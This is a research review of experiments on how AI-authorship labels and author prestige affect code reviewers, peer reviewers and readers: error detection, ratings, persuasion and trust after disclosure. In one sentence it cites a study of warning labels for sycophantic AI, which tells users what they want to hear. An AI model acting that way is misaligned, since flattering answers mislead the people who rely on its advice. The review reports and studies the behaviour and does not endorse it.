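A label can lead people to catch more errors without making them better at telling errors from sound text. In an invented example, two similar groups of reviewers read the same 40 passages, 20 of which contain an error. One group sees no label, and the other sees "written by AI".

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages flagged | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
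| Sound passages flagged | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |

The group with the label catches four more faults but also raises four more false alarms. The gap between the two rates, which measures discernment, stays at 30 points, so these reviewers are more suspicious but no better at telling faulty passages from sound ones. If they had flagged 14 faulty passages and still only four sound ones, the gap would have been 50 points.

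Most real texts contain far more sound passages than faulty ones. With the same change in rates, reviewers of a text with 20 faults among 400 passages would catch four more faults and flag 76 more sound passages, or 19 false alarms for each extra fault caught. The extra suspicion can still be worthwhile when a missed fault does serious harm.

To measure discernment, researchers have to know where the faults are. This is easier in code review, in which programmers examine a colleague's proposed change to a program before it takes effect, because a researcher can plant a bug and know which line the reviewers should question.

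### An experiment at Microsoft

The largest recent experiment on labels in code review is Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026). In October and November 2025, 447 full-time software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three pieces came from earlier research and contained two, two and four planted bugs. The fourth, a noughts-and-crosses game that AI had written for the experiment, contained none.

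The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's job title and the disclosure about AI use. The title was either "Level 1 Engineer" or "Principal Engineer", and the note describing the change ended with a statement that AI had or had not helped to generate the code. Each engineer reviewed code under all four combinations. After each review, the engineers rated the code and its author and said whether they would recommend the author for a job.

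The AI label had no detectable effect on any of these answers. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.034 standard deviations lower with the label (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061), while a senior title raised them by 0.178 standard deviations. Engineers also rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it.

Butler and colleagues planted bugs in the code but did not report how many the engineers found. Their closest measure is the number of comments each reviewer left, which neither label changed. That number is a poor measure of detection because it counts a comment about a security hole the same as one suggesting a better variable name. Partway through, the researchers also had to require at least one comment, because some engineers had left none even on code with bugs. The experiment therefore shows how labels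 affect opinions of code, but not whether they help reviewers find bugs.

The null result is fairly precise as a finding about opinions. Butler and colleagues compare it with research by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent. On the Microsoft scale, that penalty would be about 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the largest drop within the null result's confidence interval.

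This assumes that most of the engineers noticed the sentence about AI, but the researchers did not check whether they had. In optional written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 about other code, so at least some noticed. If the label affected only those who noticed it, the effect on them would be the overall effect divided by the share who noticed. If half of the engineers noticed, the interval for that half would extend to a fall of 0.26, which is still smaller than Gai's penalty. If a third noticed, it would extend to a fall of 0.39, and a penalty as large as Gai's would be possible.

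According to the paper's title, reviewers stop penalising AI use once it is normal. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 81.2% used it in their own reviews. This explanation is plausible, particularly because Gai and colleagues found almost no penalty among reviewers who had adopted AI. But the Microsoft sample included too few non-users to test it, and people at one company have much in common besides using AI.

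The contrast with seniority is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the study made seniority more prominent than AI use. The author's job title stayed at the top of the screen beside a name and photo, while AI use appeared only in the note. The first question after each review also asked for the author's seniority, so engineers had just thought about it when they rated the code. No question drew their attention to AI use in the same way.

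The two estimates are also hard to tell apart statistically. As the researchers specify their model, both are comparisons with junior authors who did not use AI. By a rough calculation from the published interval, the estimates (0.178 and 0.034) differ by about 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ .09). Seniority clearly affected the ratings, but the experiment gives only moderate evidence that it affected them more than AI use did.

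### Accepting good changes and rejecting bad ones

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring discernment. The researchers asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision, which was either correct or incorrect and was labelled as human or AI. They could therefore count how often participants accepted an incorrect revision or rejected a correct one.

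The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but the complexity of the code did. Reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Knowing that AI wrote the code may be of little help to a reviewer who can't follow it.

The experiment could still have missed a useful effect. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people per label judged one. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, such as the rise from 50% to 70% in the invented example. A 10-point increase in detection would matter to a software company, but this experiment would probably not have found it.

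An older and smaller experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people from a university community, mostly students, to check and repair Java code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes. They told only half of the participants where the code came from.

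Participants who were told that AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = .042), a difference of about 1.6 bugs per person. They did better on eight of the bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised AI had written the code.

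This study is the best evidence that knowing the source helps people deal with errors, but it can't show whether they became better at telling good code from bad or just more suspicious of all of it. Every section that participants had to check contained at least one bug, so a person who distrusted everything and rewrote it would have scored well. With only 14 people in each group, the size of the benefit is also very uncertain. Some of the errors were crude by current standards. In one task, Copilot had given a lion feathers, which a person expecting AI errors might spot quickly. Current models make fewer errors of that kind, and their remaining errors may be harder to see.

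The two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Tang and colleagues compared people who knew AI was involved with people who didn't, gave them 20 minutes per task and let them run the code. Singh and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one and measured a single decision to accept or reject. A warning may be more useful to people who have the time and tools to act on it.

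People who know that work came from AI can still miss its errors. Even in the more favourable experiment, people who knew that AI had written the code failed to fix 42% of the bugs. Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also often followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI.

Some people respond to a label without finding any fault. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two AI-generated repairs for each of four security flaws. After participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the two and let them choose again.

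Most participants ignored this information, but some tended to switch to the supposedly human repair, and a few admitted preferring human work. The code hadn't changed between the two choices, so those who switched had not discovered a mistake. The second choice came straight after the announcement, which may have encouraged people to react to it, so it is more notable that most did not.

### Longer looks at labelled code

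Labels can also change how people read. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code before tools such as ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented AI tool, and rotated the labels so that some people saw a given section with the label and others saw it without.

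Reviewers looked longer at a section when it had the AI label. They spent about five seconds longer (a third more time) on one six-line section, and about 15 seconds longer (60% more) on a more complex section of 25 lines. The label made almost no difference to the time they spent on sections that were quick to read.

Participants spent more time on code with an AI label, but they did not appear to read it more closely. People's eyes make short jumps when they read line by line and longer jumps when they skim, and the jumps were the same length with and without the label. Many participants nevertheless said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

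Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That was a correlation, and better reviewers may know where to look. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in both the labelled and the unlabelled sections but, as they had told participants, did not assess detection. Scoring participants' written comments would show whether the extra seconds helped them find more faults.

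The interviews suggest one reason why an AI label might not help reviewers find errors. Of the 32 participants, 12 said that they looked for different things in AI code depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and looked for problems of style and consistency. Those who distrusted it checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and paid it little attention unless there was time to spare. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to find a logical error and another less likely. Knowing that AI wrote the code helps reviewers only if they also know which mistakes that AI tends to make.

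### What reviewers say they do

Code reviewers report checking AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who review code, most of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written mainly by AI. They answered matching questions about human and AI changes, including how they verify complicated logic.

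| Method of checking | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Work through the logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Trust the author's reasoning, or the AI's output if it passes tests | 52.6% | 15.0% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some or all of the logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Average number of methods | 3.03 | 2.90 |

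Reviewers report more testing and rewriting for AI changes, but not a wider range of checks. The average number of kinds of check is slightly lower for AI changes, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .155). Reviewers seem to replace one kind of check with another. They ask colleagues questions about their code and often accept the answers, but they rely more on what they can try for themselves when the code comes from AI, perhaps because it is less clear who can answer for it.

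That change would be sensible if it happens, because running a test can expose a fault that a confident explanation hides. But tests also have limits, which the respondents seem to recognise. For human changes, 41.0% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, compared with 23.8% for AI changes. The share who relied on their own reasoning about the critical cases rose from 28.5% for human changes to 55.2% for AI ones. This rise is hard to reconcile with the fall in mental checking, unless people now do more of their reasoning by running the code.

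The respondents reported these habits themselves and nobody watched them work, so their actual behaviour may differ. In Khojah and colleagues' study, many participants said they had been more thorough than their eye movements suggested, while others said that the label made no difference but still glanced more at the labelled code. Asking about human and AI changes side by side also encourages people to describe a difference, and saying that they check AI code carefully is the more respectable answer.

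*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated tests. The gap was largest for changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, where 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version and 21 were more willing. However, respondents always answered the question about human code first, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

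Neither survey isolates the effect of a label. Respondents describe how they review the AI changes they have seen, which may be longer, stranger or less well explained than their colleagues' work. Rahman and colleagues also asked about changes produced mainly by AI, whereas the note at Microsoft indicated only that AI had helped. Reviewers could reasonably test mainly AI-produced changes more heavily and treat AI-assisted ones as ordinary work.

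### When nearly everything has the label

As more authors use AI, an AI label becomes less useful for deciding what to check. In the earlier invented example of 100 texts, half of them by AI, an editor with time to check 50 caught an average of four errors by using the labels and 2.4 by picking at random. If 95 of the texts were by AI, and the error rates and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same, the editor would still catch four with the labels but would catch 3.84 by picking at random. The labels' advantage would fall by 90%, from 1.6 extra errors caught to 0.16.

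People may also stop noticing a label once they see it on almost everything they check. This could explain why the label did not affect the Microsoft engineers' ratings, since nearly all of them used AI. But they might equally have noticed the label and judged, correctly, that they could learn nothing from it about code they could read for themselves.

Reviewers of AI-written code seem to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes submitted by AI coding agents to public software projects over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share of changes they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

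Within half a year, reviewers lost whatever extra caution they had about AI code. In January, their approval rate for AI changes was about 7 percentage points lower than for human changes in the same projects. By June it was about 10 points higher, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That pattern would also appear if the code had improved, because reviewers have less to say about changes that need no correction. The coding agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time. Researchers could tell whether reviewers had stopped looking or had learned that the code was usually sound by planting a few faulty changes among the real ones, early and late in each reviewer's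 experience.

If lenient reviews let more faults through, programmers should have to repair AI-written changes more often afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this with a company's records. AI-labelled changes were followed by a bug fix within a week only 0.3 percentage points more often than other changes, after adjusting for how busy the programmers were (p = .78). The researchers call the result suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix repaired the change in question or something else. The comparison also excludes any fault that nobody discovered within the fortnight they examined.

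A more detailed label could stay useful even if every text had one. The AI labels in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some treated it as a specification, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. The longer looks may therefore have been partly a response to the prompt rather than to the mention of AI.

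Members of the public also seem to prefer practical wording. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 Americans to mark the words they liked and disliked in notices about AI. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. The survey measured what people liked to read, so it can't show whether such advice makes them check more or find more errors. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers text with planted errors and one of three labels: a bare AI label, one that includes the prompt, or one that lists the passages nobody has verified yet. It would count reviewers' false alarms as well as the errors they catch.

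## Whether readers stay sceptical of both AI and expert text

The editors interviewed after the abstract trial said they doubted both experts and language models. If most readers feel the same way, naming either source should make little difference to how they judge a text. But readers might instead doubt only AI text, or give extra credit only to expert text.

An experiment that includes an unlabelled group can tell these attitudes apart.

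| Attitude | AI label compared with no label | Expert label compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal doubt | No difference | No difference |
| Doubt aimed at AI | Lower ratings | No difference |
| Deference to experts | No difference | Higher ratings |

Someone who both doubts AI and defers to experts would rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written and higher when it is labelled as expert-written. Equal doubt of both is the hardest attitude to confirm, because people who trust everything would also rate the text the same under every label. Distinguishing doubt from trust requires a text with known faults or a record of what readers checked.

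### Policy messages with three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. GPT-4o wrote every message, and Gallegos and colleagues corrected its factual errors by hand. Some participants were told that the message came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, some that it came from a policy expert with the same training, and the rest weren't told who wrote it.

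The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference to that shift. The shift with the AI label was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% with the AI label and 89.3% with the human label), so disbelief doesn't explain these results.

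The AI label could still have had a modest effect, reducing persuasion by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, or 18% of the average shift. When the researchers excluded everyone who disbelieved their label, the gap between AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (p = .063). But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Those who didn't believe an expert wrote the message may have been the people who found it unconvincing, so excluding them could make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

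Older participants were an exception. Text labelled as AI-written persuaded them less than text labelled as human-written, by an estimated 3.13 points (p = .044 after correction for multiple tests).

Both labels included the word "expert", so the experiment compares an AI expert with a human one. People might react differently to a label that reads only "AI-generated".

### Equal persuasion without equal scrutiny

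The results were similar under all three labels, but a shift of nearly ten points doesn't suggest that people strongly doubted any of the messages. Nor does it show that they were gullible, since the researchers had removed the factual errors. Someone who checked every claim would have found it sound and had good reason to be persuaded.

Gallegos and colleagues measured support, confidence, perceived accuracy and willingness to share, none of which would show whether a reader had examined the message. For example, someone who sees the AI label might look up two of the message's figures, find them correct and raise their support by ten points, while someone who sees the expert label might raise theirs by the same amount without checking anything.

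*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and checking separately in 34 people who read short news articles. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and they believed their tokens were limited. Average trust was almost the same with a one-line notice about AI use (10.4 out of 15) as without one (10.3). But participants looked up the source of 42% of the articles with the notice and 31% of those without.

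This suggests that people can trust two texts equally and still check one of them more, but it is weak evidence that the notice caused the extra checking. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so they may have spent more tokens later because they were used to the system or wanted to use up their remaining tokens. Participants also most often said they checked a source because the topic interested them. Twenty-two gave this reason, while only four mentioned the use of AI.

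Trust can also fall without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices for AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Explicit warnings of this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and how objective they thought it was, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. A basic notice that they were dealing with AI had no detectable effect on trust or perceived objectivity. An editor who rates AI text lower may therefore rely on it as much as before.

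### A small penalty for AI headlines

Labels that mention only AI seem to lower ratings a little. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments, the drop was less than a third of the drop caused by a label reading "false", so people evidently did not treat the two labels as equivalent.

Their second experiment, with about 3,000 participants, tested why the label had any effect. Some participants saw the AI label with no explanation. Others read one of three definitions of it:

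- a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style
- a journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article

The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale when participants had no definition of it, and by almost as much when they read that AI had done everything. It had no significant effect under the other two definitions. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved, and they doubt unsupervised AI more than AI in general.

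Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines about equally, so it did not help readers tell them apart. The Debrief describes an experiment with a more worrying result, in which disclosing AI use made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

Labelling AI text could also make readers less sceptical of unlabelled text, in which case they should find unlabelled headlines more believable. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated these headlines. In the second experiment the difference was 0.04 points, with a confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.11, so a shift as large as the label's own effect cannot quite be ruled out. The labels did not reduce people's trust in news or journalists either, so there was no sign that doubt about AI had spread to human work.

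Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found a similar penalty in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Half saw a note at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for the policy.

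People can think a text slightly less accurate and still be just as persuaded by it, which partly reconciles the headline experiments with the policy-message ones. But this doesn't explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no fall in perceived accuracy. The word "expert" in their AI label may have offset people's doubts about AI.

The penalty may also depend on how familiar people are with AI. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the disclosure note lowered perceived accuracy less in that group. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty could well be smaller now. Because the note came after the article, it could affect how people judged what they had read but probably not how carefully they read it.

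### Research blogs in eleven countries

The readers in Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues' *Man vs. machine* (2026) were closer to professional checkers. The researchers recruited 366 people in eleven countries through the mailing lists and social media accounts of the International Food Policy Research Institute. More than 80% had at least a master's degree, and about 40% worked in research institutes. Each read a blog post, written by either a researcher or GPT-4, that summarised a study of food systems. The researchers told each participant, truthfully or falsely, which of the two had written it.

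Describing a post as AI-generated had no significant effect on how people rated its quality. The AI posts scored about 5–6% lower when participants thought that humans had written them, but telling participants that AI wrote them offset this (p < .1). Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers dislike being unsure who wrote a text and that an honest statement removes that uncertainty. Readers may also have expected less of AI and been pleasantly surprised. Neither explanation has strong support, because the effect is uncertain.

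The statements did not significantly change how long people read, or whether they intended to share the post or look up the studies it cited, so there is no sign that an AI label made these readers more careful.

With about 92 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a small penalty. In their AI statement, they also said that they had reviewed the post and took full responsibility for it, the kind of human supervision that removed the penalty in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. Participants who had never used AI rated posts about half a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the statement named AI as the author. This subgroup was small, but the result fits the idea that people who don't know AI well doubt it most.

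Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, in which participants rated their trust in scientific abstracts from −2 to 2, suggests that educated readers may give extra credit to humans rather than stay sceptical of both AI and expert text.

| Abstract | Trust when guessing the author | Trust when told the author |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

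Participants trusted the abstract more when they knew a human had written it, with or without AI editing. Knowing that AI had written all of it made almost no difference. This fits deference better than doubt about AI, but the study had only 69 participants, and having to guess may have lowered the ratings in the first column.

### Famous names in peer review

Gallegos and colleagues' policy expert had no name, but peer reviewers often know whose work they are judging. In a well-known early experiment, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They then resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them.

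Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went on to a full review, often for "serious methodological flaws". Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication.

This is weaker evidence than it may look that the original reviewers had deferred to famous departments, because these journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection whoever wrote it, the journals would reject at least eight of them 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so their results can't separate the effect of prestige from the luck of getting different referees.

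*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison more recently. It used a finance paper by two of the team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. In the main comparison, reviewers agreed to take part before they saw any name, so the name could not influence who volunteered. Each group had just over 100 reviewers.

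| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The name of the famous author, Smith, lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and the name of the unknown author, Inoua, raised it by about 17. Reviewers deferred to Smith and were harder on Inoua, so people can doubt human sources as well as machines. Reviewers were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name, even though the data and conclusions were the same.

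Huber and colleagues explain this as a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything they do. Some deference may be reasonable, since a strong record can be evidence about a new paper. But the experiment didn't measure how many errors reviewers found, so it doesn't show whether they checked the paper less carefully under Smith's name.

Kanu Okike and colleagues tested how author prestige affects reviewers in an experiment described in Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). They wrote a fake paper with five subtle errors and sent it to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. Some saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as its authors, and others saw no names. With the names visible, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% without them. Reviewers who saw the names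 also rated the methods higher, but both groups found the same number of errors.

The names therefore changed reviewers' verdicts but did not detectably change how well they found errors. However, Okike said in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Reviewers found so few errors even when the names were hidden that the famous names could hardly have made detection much worse, so easier errors would have provided a better test.

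Other evidence on prestige is less consistent. Okike noted that several earlier randomised trials had found no bias when reviewers knew the authors' identities. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* reports that controlled experiments are rare, often cover only one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. Huber's and Okike's teams each used a single paper and very eminent authors, so their results are probably at the upper end of the effect an author's name can have. In the Microsoft code review experiment, a senior job title raised ratings only slightly.

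### Who doubts AI and who defers to experts

Members of the public are most clearly sceptical of AI in particular when a label mentions only AI. This scepticism is slight, seems to depend on readers assuming that no human was involved, and may not change what they end up believing. It appears to be stronger among older people and people who have never used AI.

Peer reviewers seem more inclined to defer, at least when the author is famous. A vague credential may not be enough to earn deference, since the unnamed policy expert was not detectably more persuasive than an unnamed author. There is less evidence about how reviewers respond to AI labels, but the highly educated blog readers did not rate labelled text lower.

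The idea that readers doubt AI and expert text equally has the least support. People who treated AI and human experts alike were open to being persuaded by both, and reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name were much less critical than those who saw no name. Editors who say they doubt everyone may be sincere, but a journal shouldn't rely on this to keep its reviewing even-handed. Hiding authors' names would probably make verdicts fairer, although Okike's results give no reason to expect reviewers to find more errors.

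## How declaring AI use changes trust in the author

Readers' opinion of an author can affect how they judge a text, as the experiments with famous names show. Declaring AI use can lower that opinion. The disclosure penalty is the drop in trust or ratings when an author declares AI use but the text stays the same.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). In one experiment, students judged a lecturer who had graded a test. Some learned that the lecturer had used AI, some that a teaching assistant had helped, and others heard nothing about help. Glessmer (2025), who summarises the research for university teachers, reports that students trusted the lecturer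 less after the AI disclosure than in either other case.

Ober puts the students' loss of trust at 16%. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages are differences in average ratings, not the share of people who stopped trusting, so every student might have trusted the lecturer slightly less.

### Wording, rules and exposure

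Schilke and Reimann found that even softened disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, lowered trust compared with saying nothing. This is discouraging for authors who write the precise declarations that Leung recommends, although a precise statement may still reduce trust less than a vague one. A reviewer who trusts the author a little less can also still learn from a precise statement which parts to check.

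Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Any credit people gave authors for volunteering the information, or indifference to a statement everyone has to make, was too weak to prevent the loss of trust. Trust also fell whether or not people already knew that AI was involved.

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector, than when the author disclosed it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found a similar pattern for public health messages. When the message disclosed AI use at the start, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they still trusted the institution behind it. Without a disclosure, people did not suspect AI use, and when they learned of it afterwards, they trusted the institution much less.

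An author who cares only about being trusted should therefore compare the trust they would certainly lose by declaring AI use with the trust they might lose if exposed. If exposure would lose them twice as much trust as declaring, declaring is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. Few authors who use AI to polish their prose are that likely to be exposed. Schilke and Reimann recommend that organisations either make disclosure voluntary or enforce a mandatory rule and tell people that they will enforce it. Glessmer doubts the second option because it relies on AI detectors.

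### Why a declaration lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a lecturer to grade tests personally, or at least to have another person do it, and a lecturer who declares AI use reveals that they have broken that expectation. Breaking such norms lowers trust much more than following them raises it, so the credit for honesty doesn't make up for the loss.

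In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divided legitimacy into three perceptions. Typicality is how normal the person's way of working seems, commitment is how dedicated and responsible the person seems, and authenticity is whether the work seems sincere and reflects the person's own judgement. They propose that people first notice that AI use is unusual, then begin to doubt the person's commitment and authenticity, and so trust the person less.

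In one experiment, 94 people were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (p = .03), a drop of 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, so the drop could be trivial or quite large. If the estimated difference is right, a randomly chosen person who saw no disclosure would trust the director more than a randomly chosen person who saw one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

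People who saw the disclosure also rated the director lower on typicality, commitment and authenticity, and those ratings statistically accounted for the loss of trust. But the researchers only measured these three perceptions and did not vary them separately, so they acknowledge that they cannot prove the lower ratings came before the loss of trust. Someone who had already lost trust in the director might then have rated the director as less committed.

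A separate analysis by Schilke and Reimann suggests that honesty does earn some trust. They attribute a fall of 0.63 points to lower perceived commitment, which is more than the total fall of 0.43. Among people who thought the director equally committed, those who saw the disclosure would therefore have trusted the director about 0.2 points more. With only 94 participants, this could easily be chance. If it is true, authors who show commitment in some other way could gain trust by disclosing AI use.

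The evidence that people spontaneously have these three concerns is weaker. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Fifty-four had no concerns about whether the disclosure was socially appropriate, and the researchers questioned only the other 76 further. They asked whether the behaviour was "common practice", whether the acquaintance was doing the job properly, and whether the action was right and sincere. The answers mostly concerned typicality, commitment and authenticity respectively, as would be expected from questions that came close to naming those concerns.

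Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared several kinds of writing, from letters of encouragement to encyclopedia entries. They asked 261 people in Japan to rate a text's author, then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text and asked them to rate the author again. AI had in fact written every text. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and personal writing. A paper's methods section is more like an encyclopedia entry than a personal letter, so its author may lose less trust. But participants had formed an opinion of the author before they learned about the AI, so the experiment is closer to discovering undeclared AI use than to reading an ordinary declaration.

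### Editing and generating text

The penalty also depends on what AI did. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories for *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* Some writers had worked alone, some had used ChatGPT only to edit their drafts, and some had let it write the first draft. Then 786 other people rated the texts from one to five stars. About half knew how the writer had used AI, and the rest did not.

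| How the writer used AI | Effect of disclosure on essay ratings | Effect of disclosure on story ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No clear change | No clear change |
| To edit | No significant change | Lower (p = .011) |
| To write the first draft | Lower (p < .001) | Lower (p < .001) |

The experiment by Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, and raters today may expect much better writing from AI. But the difference between editing and drafting still matters to journals, because many authors use AI only to polish their prose. Editing carried no clear penalty for essays, which resemble academic writing more than stories do. Schilke and Reimann found that even proofreading reduced trust, but they measured trust in the person, whereas Li and colleagues measured the quality of the text, so an author could lose some trust and still get the same rating for the work.

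Disclosure also made raters disagree significantly more about the same text when ChatGPT had drafted an essay or edited a story. This would happen if only some raters cared about AI use. If half of them took off 0.6 stars and the other half took off nothing, the average would fall by only 0.3 stars, but an author's result would depend much more on who did the rating. Similarly, at a journal that sends each paper to two referees, the result for an author who declares AI use might depend more on which referees are chosen.

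Raters who were confident in their own writing deducted 0.32 stars from essays that ChatGPT had drafted, and less confident raters deducted 0.23. Li and colleagues conclude that confident writers are more likely to penalise AI use, but the confidence intervals for these essays overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. If the conclusion is right, it matters for peer review, since most referees are experienced writers.

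The penalty for disclosing AI use can change which texts rank highest. Disclosure significantly reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays in the top-rated tenth. It had little effect on the ranking of stories, perhaps because ChatGPT's stories had a smaller advantage to begin with.

### Creative work and established names

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tried repeatedly to find conditions under which the penalty for AI-labeled writing would disappear. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people over about two years. Participants read the same poem or story, but some believed a human had written it and others believed AI had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

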